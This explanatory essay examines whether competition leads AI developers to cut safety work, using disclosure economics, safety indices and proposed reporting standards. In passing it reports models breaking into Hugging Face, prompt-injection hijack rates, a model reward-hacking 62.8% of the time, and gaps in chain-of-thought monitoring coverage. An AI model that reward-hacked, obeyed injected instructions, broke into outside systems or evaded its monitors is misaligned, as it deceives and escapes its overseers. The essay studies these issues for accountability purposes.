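The scores provide little evidence about the effects of competition. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, and all of them scored at least 60%. If competition were the main reason for poor scores, these companies should probably have done worse, since they include the closest rivals in frontier AI. But they also face more public attention and can afford more people to write documentation, which may hide an effect of competition. The low score on weight security could mean that companies neglect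 work customers cannot see, but ordinary secrecy would explain it equally well.

### Shortened testing

A company can save time by testing less, as the invented company Larkfield did. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that, shortly before the April 2025 framework appeared, OpenAI was reported to have significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) mentions a further allegation that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

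The allegation about earlier versions may be the more serious one. OpenAI says in its framework that its tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model it is about to release. A test of an earlier version can miss capabilities the model gains afterwards. How much this matters depends on how much training follows the test, which outsiders usually do not know.

OpenAI says it wants faster tests because new training methods let it improve and release models more often. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests for rough indicators of dangerous capability. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for deeper testing, such as trials with human experts or in a biology laboratory. If the automated results stay below a preset level, the group may decide that no further action is needed.

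Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model before an expert has prepared the first session. But experts still have to test the model for the company to know whether the automated scores measure what it thinks they measure. OpenAI attributes the faster pace of releases to better methods, but one would also expect a company with close competitors to release models faster.

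Testing less often can make the tests better. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to sacrifice thoroughness for frequency. Google runs a full assessment before the first release of a new model and repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine its original reasons for accepting the risk. Either policy could save a company time in a race but could also be sensible without competitive pressure.

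An outsider can't attribute a short test to competition without knowing how long the company originally planned to test and what it knew about rivals' launches. Meta promises to include the time and resources spent on evaluations in the reports that accompany its models, which would show how long the tests took but not how long the company had planned for them to take. For now, the reports about OpenAI are consistent with either competitive pressure or a change of method.

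By November 2026 OpenAI described its practice very differently. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company adds that these requirements slow its releases and that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its standards. Here too, outsiders must rely on the company's own account of how long the reviews take.

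### Companies that slowed down

Companies have accepted delays despite competition. OpenAI said it slowed down in the summer of 2026 because its models had broken into Hugging Face and because early evidence indicated that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had put on hold, under new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

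OpenAI's framework is stricter about models at the Critical level, requiring the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. After its two-week pause in training, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when it specified those safeguards and when it should have treated the model as Critical, neither of which the public can determine.

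The slowdown shows that a developer will accept some delay after a serious failure. It is weaker evidence of how a developer behaves in ordinary times, because the break-in had already exposed OpenAI to scrutiny and given it an urgent security problem to fix.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better counter-example, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first large stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

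In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards a law he proposes to regulate the pace of frontier AI. Anthropic may therefore have wanted to persuade lawmakers as well as to gain time for safety work. If such a law later bound its rivals too, the company would recover some of what it had given up. Amodei writes that competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real", but he opposes a complete halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Competition probably limits how long a delay he would accept, although it did not prevent this one.

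The warning in Anthropic's prospectus that safety measures could set it back against competitors is weak evidence of an actual loss. Companies tend to list even remote dangers in a prospectus, because investors can sue over any they leave out. Amodei does say in his essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead, but outsiders cannot easily check how much.

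The six-week delay may also have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. This estimate comes from a model, and the true figure could be quite different. But a small effect is plausible, because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals have not agreed to wait.

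If Anthropic's own progress slips by only a few days, the company gives up little of its technical lead, and its decision is little evidence of whether it would accept a large loss for safety. If its next model reaches customers six weeks late, the company gives up much more commercially, while the world gains hardly any extra time. The delay could still be useful if Anthropic uses it to fix security weaknesses, a benefit that an estimate of dates does not include.

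## Why voluntary disclosure does not expose every careless developer

A careful developer can publish evidence of how it works instead of waiting for outsiders to discover it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that nearly all sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so, because buyers grow suspicious of those who stay silent. This process is called unravelling. If it worked fully in AI, people could identify a careless developer by its failure to publish, and no law would need to require disclosure.

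### Unravelling among five developers

Suppose five developers sell models that differ only in safety. Buyers who knew how safe each model was would value that safety at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each developer knows its own number and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Buyers pay each silent developer the average value of all the silent ones.

At the start nobody has disclosed anything, so buyers pay everyone 60. If disclosure is free, the developers at 80 and 100 gain by disclosing. That leaves 20, 40 and 60, which average 40, so the developer at 60 now gains by disclosing too. The table follows the process to its end, and also shows what happens if disclosure costs 15. (A developer that would gain exactly nothing stays silent.)

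| Round | Buyers pay for silence | Who discloses if it is free | Who discloses if it costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 and 100 | 80 (keeps 65) and 100 (keeps 85) |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 60 (keeps 45) |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | Nobody, since 40 would keep only 25 |
| 4 | 20 | Nobody | The process has already stopped |

If disclosure is free, only the developer at 20 stays silent, and buyers can infer that it is the worst. If disclosure costs 15, the developers at 20 and 40 both stay silent, and buyers pay each of them 30. The worst developer then gets 10 more than its safety is worth. The developer at 40 gets 10 less, but disclosing would cost it more than the 10 it would recover. At a cost of 25, the developer at 60 would also stay silent, and at any cost above 40, nobody would disclose.

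The outcome also depends on buyers' initial beliefs. If they already believed that only the worst developer stays silent, they would pay a silent developer 20. The developer at 40 would then prefer to disclose and keep 25, which would make the buyers' belief correct. So when disclosure costs 15, the same market can settle in either of two states.

### Labels on salad dressing

Disclosure in real markets is often incomplete. The research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the question of why sellers do not disclose through unravelling as one of three key theoretical issues.

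American food companies could choose whether to put nutrition labels on most products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made labels compulsory. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared supermarket checkout records for salad dressings from before and after the change. Salad dressing is a good test case for voluntary disclosure because a producer can measure fat and print the figure cheaply.

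Before the law required all dressings to print their fat content, every low-fat dressing already had a label, as the theory predicts for the best products. Most of the fattier ones did not. The dressings without labels varied widely in fat, so a shopper could not tell a moderately fatty one from the fattiest. After the law took effect, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales.

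If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the new labels could not have disappointed them. They may instead have assumed the average, like the buyers who pay 30 to the developers at 20 and 40. When those two developers have to disclose, one's price falls to 20 and the other's rises to 40. But buyers have reason to assume the average only when disclosure is expensive, and labels were cheap. It seems more likely that many shoppers never thought about the missing label. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully exclude other causes, such as a growing dislike of fat, though it would be odd for that to begin just as the labels appeared.

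### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Voluntary disclosure exposes every careless developer only if buyers treat silence as bad news, disclosure costs little, and the claims are true. All three conditions hold less well for AI than for salad dressing.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people interpret silence in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who revealed nothing. Senders also withheld more when they expected receivers to judge silence leniently, and on average their expectations were accurate.

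In the example with five developers, a buyer of this kind might keep paying silent developers 50 whatever happened. The developers at 20 and 40 would then both stay silent even if disclosure were free, and buyers would overpay them by 20 on average. Feedback reduced such mistakes in the experiment, but customers of AI companies get little of it. Serious failures are rare and many happen out of sight, so a customer who ignores a missing safety test will probably never learn what the test would have found.

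A developer may also stay silent because it does not know how safe its model is. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if some sellers do not know their own quality, because bad sellers can pass for ignorant ones. Suppose a sixth developer joins the five and has never tested its model, so buyers can only estimate its safety at the average, 60. If the developer at 20 also stays silent, buyers cannot tell the two apart and pay each of them 40. AI developers are often unsure how safe their models are. If buyers accept "we have not tested for that" as an excuse, developers have a reason not to test, because a developer that skips a test has no bad result to withhold.

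Writing the document is the smallest burden of disclosure. A developer may have to run expensive trials to have anything worth reporting, and the disclosure may reveal trade secrets or give attackers useful details. It also attracts criticism that a rival avoids by disclosing nothing. When Anthropic disclosed that its filters had been off for contractors, the headlines were about Anthropic, not the rivals that had stayed silent.

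AI differs most from food in how hard it is to check whether a disclosure is true. Anyone can send a bottle of dressing to a laboratory, so a producer that lies about fat will probably get caught. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, independent tests of AI models do not always confirm what developers report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often give too little detail about their evaluations for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately discloses how far the test questions overlap with its training data, and a model that has already seen the questions can score misleadingly well.

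A developer can also mislead buyers without saying anything false, by choosing which results to publish. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave when they act as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers who hid malicious instructions in a text could hijack Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, the best result on that test. But on a test of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, against 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

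Those are two different Google models, but suppose one model had both results. Its developer could publish the 2.3% and leave out the 62.8%. Buyers could hold the omission against the developer only if they knew that a test for reward hacking existed and that other companies did well on it. Salad dressing, by contrast, has one number to disclose, and anyone can see whether it is missing.

Gray Swan's tracker avoids this problem because it tests models whether or not their developers report anything. But it measures only how the models behave, so it cannot reveal hidden work such as weight security.

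### How much AI companies publish

The transparency index by Wan and colleagues scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. It covers training data, computing and effects on society as well as risks and safeguards, so a company can be careful about safety and still score badly. The index has appeared three times:

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
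| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies submitted reports, or researchers searched for them |

The rise and later fall in these averages are partly due to changes in method. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but in 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which could include information that was not yet public. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which was real disclosure, but they did so because the researchers asked.

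In 2025 the researchers substantially revised the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track their use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 therefore doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. The newcomers don't explain the whole fall, because six companies from the previous edition lost between 2 and 37 points each, or 15.5 on average. The small losses, such as Amazon's 2 and Anthropic's 5, could easily come from the new indicators. Meta's loss of 29 is harder to explain that way. Mistral lost 37, but it was one of six companies for which the researchers had to collect the information themselves.

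Changes in individual disclosures are better evidence of a retreat than the averages. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it did not, even though it had one of the highest scores.

Scores varied widely, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, seven companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36, and the bottom three averaged 15. If unravelling were strong, IBM's openness should make the companies below it look worse and push them to disclose more. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

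Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google, so the expense of compiling documents probably isn't what keeps the big developers from disclosing more. The big developers may have more secrets to protect, and they may gain less from openness because customers come to them for the most capable models anyway. The three top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which perhaps ask their suppliers more questions than consumers do, but three companies are too few to show that this explains their scores.

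### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more directly. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Their evidence, up to 3 June 2026, came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table compares these grades with those in the previous edition (2025), on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

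| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points. The institute also added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and two of the eight earlier reviewers left and one joined. Some indicators concern a company's politics more than its safety work, such as whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025.

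Meta answered the survey in 2026 after not answering in 2025, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers could hold silence against a company because the institute sent every company the same questions and recorded who replied. Ordinary customers have no such record. It is unclear how much of xAI's fall came from its silence. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, but xAI's grades for governance and its safety framework also fell, and the reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

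The Future of Life Institute hopes that the grades will put reputational pressure on companies and so offset the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. Five of the companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, which is some sign of progress. However, the institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the deadlines alone could explain the timing.

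An overall grade can also hide weakened safety commitments. The reviewers reported that the top four companies in the table, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− over the same period, presumably because the rest of the document was still more detailed than its rivals'. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had no published framework, got worse grades but avoided being accused of breaking their word.

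### Late and missing system cards

The clearest case of silence is a model released without a system card, because developers customarily publish one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

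The consequences were mild. Some 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google, OpenAI and xAI all kept selling their models. Silence is also hard to interpret. A less capable model may really not need a full report, as OpenAI said of its own, but a developer that had found something embarrassing could say the same thing.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish system cards and basic evaluations, and asked Meta to make its model card more substantive. In the next edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, reviewers lowered both Chinese companies from D to F for risk assessment. Such a grade costs a company money only if customers or investors act on it. Many people choose these companies' models because they can download them and run them on their own machines, which they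 can do whether or not there is a system card.

Google did better with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, publishing a safety report alongside the model. In *AI #190*, thezvi called it "a robust safety report", but this was a first impression before a detailed review. Criticism of the earlier delay may have helped, but by then some laws also required developers to publish safety information.

### Claims that anyone can copy

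Once buyers treat silence as a bad sign, a careless developer can publish a false safety claim. The theory of unravelling rules this out by assuming that nobody can lie. Without that assumption, a statement such as "we test our models thoroughly" does not help buyers identify careful developers, because a careless developer can make it just as easily.

Long considers the extreme case of a certificate whose result is unrelated to quality. Sellers will buy it if certification raises the price they get by more than the fee. That calculation is the same for good and bad sellers, so they all make the same choice. Buyers therefore learn nothing from the certificate and pay nothing extra for it, so no seller buys one. An unchecked safety claim is like this certificate without the fee. Every developer can publish one, so it doesn't change buyers' estimates of a developer's safety.

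In practice, a developer that publishes a false statement risks a lawsuit or a scandal, and the risk is greater if the statement is precise. If Larkfield wrote that specialists had tested the final version of Heron for four weeks, a leaked calendar could prove it wrong. The same calendar would not disprove its actual statement, that experts tested Heron for biological risk. Readers can therefore learn a little more from a precise claim than from a vague one, even when nobody has checked either, and they have some reason to wonder why a developer chose to be vague.

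A costly signal works differently. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a university degree can show an employer that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able students find the degree easier to get. Sending the signal has to be worthwhile for a good type but not for a bad one, so expense alone is not enough.

Suppose an AI developer promises to pay a customer 300 if anyone shows that it skipped safety work. As in the earlier example, buyers pay 112 to a developer they trust and 100 to one they do not, so trust is worth 12. If a careless developer has a 10% chance of being caught, the promise would cost it 30 on average, which is more than 12, so it will not make the promise. A careful developer might face a 1% chance of a mistaken finding, which would cost it 3 on average. It also spends 5 on safety work, which leaves it 4 ahead of a careless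 developer that promises nothing.

Whether the promise separates careful developers from careless ones depends heavily on the chance of catching a careless one. If that chance is only 2%, the promise costs a careless developer 6 on average, so it makes the promise too and buyers can no longer tell the two apart. Raising the payment to 650 would deter the careless developer by increasing its average cost to 13. But the careful developer would then lose an average of 6.5 to mistaken findings and end up only half a unit ahead of a careless one that stayed silent. If both were equally likely to be found at fault, no payment would separate them.

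Many expensive gestures are weak signals of safety because a careless developer can make them as easily as a careful one. An advertising campaign about safety, for example, costs both the same. A six-week delay such as Anthropic's is a somewhat better signal if outsiders can confirm it, because a careful company gets security fixes it wanted, while a careless one would only lose six weeks. Admitting a failure is more believable than self-praise because it hurts the developer, but a careless developer with ten failures could admit only the most harmless one and look candid.

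Giving outsiders access to internal records is harder for a careless developer to imitate. Access takes some staff time and puts some secrets at risk for careful and careless developers alike, but outsiders would find skipped work only at the careless one. If Larkfield handed over its test logs, they would show that the specialists had stopped after nine days.

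## What a disclosure standard has to specify

Larkfield could publish an accurate but misleading system card for Heron because nobody else had settled what a system card must contain. A disclosure standard is a common rule that specifies which safety facts developers publish, how they measure them, which models are covered, when and in what form the information appears, and what developers may withhold. If the rule leaves a gap in any of these parts, a careless developer can follow its wording and still skip the work.

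### Five indicators for monitoring a model's reasoning

Most leading AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, can check this text for signs of harmful behaviour. The text helps only while the model needs it for difficult reasoning and it stays readable and accurate. Designs that do more of the reasoning internally may make models faster or more capable, so competition could push developers to make their models harder to monitor.

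*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers report five indicators every quarter or with each new model. The table gives the paper's score out of 25 for each indicator and the result of its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which received identical marks.

| Indicator | What developers would report | Score | Audit |
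|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access and model design | Access to the full reasoning for qualified outsiders, plus relevant details of the model's architecture | 22 for access, 17 for design | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | 18 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Several tests of whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer | 19 to 20 | Partial |
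| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses in tests | 19 | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as see the model's actions | 16 | Full |

Davies and Bearman chose these indicators from 21 candidates, which came from research papers, developers' publications and their own analysis of what monitoring depends on. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria: how informative it is, whether a way to measure it exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily developers can collect it, and how likely they are to agree to publish it. The final list has at least one indicator for each condition that monitoring depends on, such as readable text. When two candidates tied, as naturalness did at 18 points with a measure of how much of its reasoning the model writes out, they chose the more direct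 measure.

The scores are rough. One researcher assigned them and another reviewed them, and they had defined only the values 1 and 5. Ten of the 25 points depend on what developers find easy or acceptable. Davies and Bearman describe real incidents in which a monitor failed as the most direct evidence of failure, but counts of these incidents got 18 points, one fewer than detection in tests. A lawmaker might well choose the incident counts instead, because a lawmaker does not need developers to agree.

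In the audit of disclosures up to mid-October 2026, no developer fully reports all five indicators, but each indicator has been reported by at least one developer. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible. That is probably true of uplift, but the inference is weaker for the other four, because a "partial" mark can mean that a company used only one method, put the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or published a summary instead of the underlying data. The audit also shows that companies sometimes publish unwelcome results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though it released the model anyway.

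### Which facts, measured how

A disclosure standard has to require facts that answer readers' questions. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call a failure to do this a specification gap. For example, some training data rules require developers to say whether a dataset contains personal information, but this doesn't tell people whether it contains theirs.

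Davies and Bearman's detection indicator has a similar gap. They ask developers to disclose important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use, but leave aside whether the monitor covers all relevant activity. Yet OpenAI has said its monitor would probably have caught the models that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running. Suppose Larkfield's monitor catches 95% of harmful behaviour in tests but covers only 40% of what its models do. Larkfield can report the 95% figure even though, if harmful behaviour is spread evenly across that activity, the monitor catches only 38% of it.

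Developers also need rules for measurement, but Davies and Bearman mostly do not prescribe particular tests, so that developers can adopt better ones and have less opportunity to optimise for a known test. This makes it hard for readers to compare companies. All three developers got full marks for uplift, for example, but they use different tasks, conditions and metrics. A careless developer could also pick the scenarios in which its monitor does best.

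*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to tests for chemical and biological weapons capabilities. It lets developers choose the test but requires them to describe it in detail. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison such as human performance, and the conclusions. The criteria are specific enough that a developer can't satisfy them with a vague answer. For instance, developers must say whether anyone independently checked the answer key, rather than how they created the test. For full credit, a developer must also state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability and whether it decided this before running the test. Otherwise Larkfield could see that Heron had scored 62% and then announce that the danger began at 70%.

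The format of a test can hide a difference in ability between models. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in a version where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and note that SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But a developer careless about safety could choose the easier format on purpose.

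Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. These were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they checked, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, for example, or stated concretely what evidence would disprove its conclusions. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, which gives a much clearer idea of the danger. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

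The problem extends beyond weapons tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, so readers could rarely compare two accounts. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

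A perfect STREAM score would not show that Larkfield had been careful. McCaslin and colleagues assess only the reporting, so a developer can run a badly flawed test and still comply if the developer describes the flaws. Their first version also covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), not sessions in which specialists try to get help from a model. Larkfield could therefore meet all the criteria without mentioning its nine days.

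### Which models, and when

A result is informative only if readers know which version of a model produced it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version. The newer version did better on cyberattack tests and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Under STREAM, developers must say whether they tested the version they released. If they tested only a different one, then to get full credit they must estimate how much its capabilities differ from those of the released version. Under this rule, Larkfield would have to disclose that it had trained Heron further after the specialists finished.

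A standard that applies only to released models does not cover models that a company is using only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Some models, like Anthropic's "Model 2", may never be released.

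The definition of an internal model can also create a loophole. Some researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. Under that definition, Larkfield could give one friendly customer access to a model and stop reporting on it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining internal models by what they are used for, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure, whether or not customers can use them too. Delaney and colleagues also include internal versions of public models that have fewer filters or wider access to company systems.

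The two proposals organise their questions differently. Delaney and colleagues consider two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals one, and ask developers for evidence of means, motive and opportunity in each case. For a misbehaving model, that means what it is capable of, whether it has shown signs of harmful aims, and what access and supervision it has. Charnock and colleagues list questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They would start with four:

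- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its system for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The answer to the last question is a number, but the standard would still have to define what counts as a review. Otherwise, if an engineer at Larkfield approved 200 changes in an hour without reading them, the company could claim that a human expert had reviewed all 200.

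Reports tied to releases would leave out work unrelated to the released model, so Charnock and colleagues prefer a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how the company uses internal models. Larkfield might decide that none of its changes was significant, but it would still have to report within 90 days. Under the same proposal, companies would report the average share of internal computing that went to internal models over the month before publication, so a developer that knows which month counts can behave differently in the other two months.

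### What form, and what to withhold

If information is scattered across blog posts, appendices and research papers, few people will put it together. Under STREAM, only information in the report itself counts. A developer that leaves out human scores on a test fails the criterion for reporting them, even if the test's creators have published them elsewhere. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing, so readers can see which parts of the report are weak.

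All of these proposals allow some secrecy. Davies and Bearman would give only qualified outsiders access to a model's raw reasoning, because it can contain dangerous information and rivals could use it to train their own models. Delaney and colleagues recommend describing defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, since a public description could help someone evade those defences. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

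Without this last rule, a careless developer could hide any embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. Under the rule, Larkfield could still keep the result from the public, but not from everyone. Secrecy rules are harder to get right when the developer decides what an outsider may publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. Requiring approval protects trade secrets, but a company could also refuse it to protect its reputation, unless the standard limits the reasons for refusing.

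Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping some reviews confidential so that companies are more open with reviewers. This may well help a regulator find skipped work, which would raise the chance of detection, d. But it would not raise the extra price, p, because customers cannot reward a careful developer for a report they never see. For customers to pay more, the regulator or evaluator would have to publish at least its verdict.

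### When developers improve only what they report

Publishing a measure can lead firms to improve it at the expense of things it doesn't capture. The best-known evidence comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing "report cards" with individual surgeons' death rates after bypass operations. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of illness that were not in the data, so they could improve their figures by turning away the patients most likely to die.

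Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients look equally ill in their records, but a surgeon can tell that 20 of them are in worse condition. With surgery, 1% of the healthier patients and 10% of the sicker ones die, an average of 2.8 deaths. Without surgery, 15% of the sicker ones die. If the surgeon refuses to operate on those 20, the published death rate for surgery falls from 2.8% to 1%, but average deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

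Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this using records of elderly American patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states performed more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

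Other studies had found dramatic improvements in New York, but they considered only patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. Surgeons cannot change who has a heart attack, so they could not improve this measure by turning patients away. The report cards also led more of the sicker patients to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them, according to NBER's digest of the study, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. The harm outweighed this benefit in the short run, and the study did not measure whether surgeons improved over a longer period.

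An AI developer could likewise avoid difficult test scenarios, or move staff from weight security to whatever the standard measures. Davies and Bearman reply that with several indicators, a developer that improves one and neglects another will have a visibly inconsistent record. But this reveals neglect only in areas the indicators cover. The bypass study suggests also measuring a group that the developer cannot select. For example, a monitor's failure rate should be calculated over all the activity it is supposed to cover, including activity it never received. For the same reason, someone other than the developer should choose at least some test scenarios.

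### When a minimum becomes a maximum

A standard may also lead careful developers to do less. In the earlier example, buyers would value the five developers' safety at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If a standard certifies everyone at 60 or above without publishing the numbers, buyers pay the three certified developers the average, 80. The developer at 100 could then save money by cutting its safety to 60, and buyers could not tell. If the developer at 80 does the same and buyers realise that both have cut their safety, the price falls to 60. The standard could still improve safety among less careful developers, because the developer at 40 now has a reason to reach 60.

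Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat their proposal as "a ceiling rather than a floor". They respond that their list is incomplete and that others should improve it, but this gives companies no reason to do more. Publishing results on a scale is better because, if buyers can see the numbers, the developer at 100 keeps its higher price. STREAM similarly grades reporting, giving half credit for meeting a minimum level and full credit for meeting a more demanding one.

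The standard could also become stricter as the best companies improve. Reed and colleagues recorded the best current practice for each criterion, which a later version could adopt as the new minimum. However, a developer may hold back an improvement if it expects the improvement to become compulsory.

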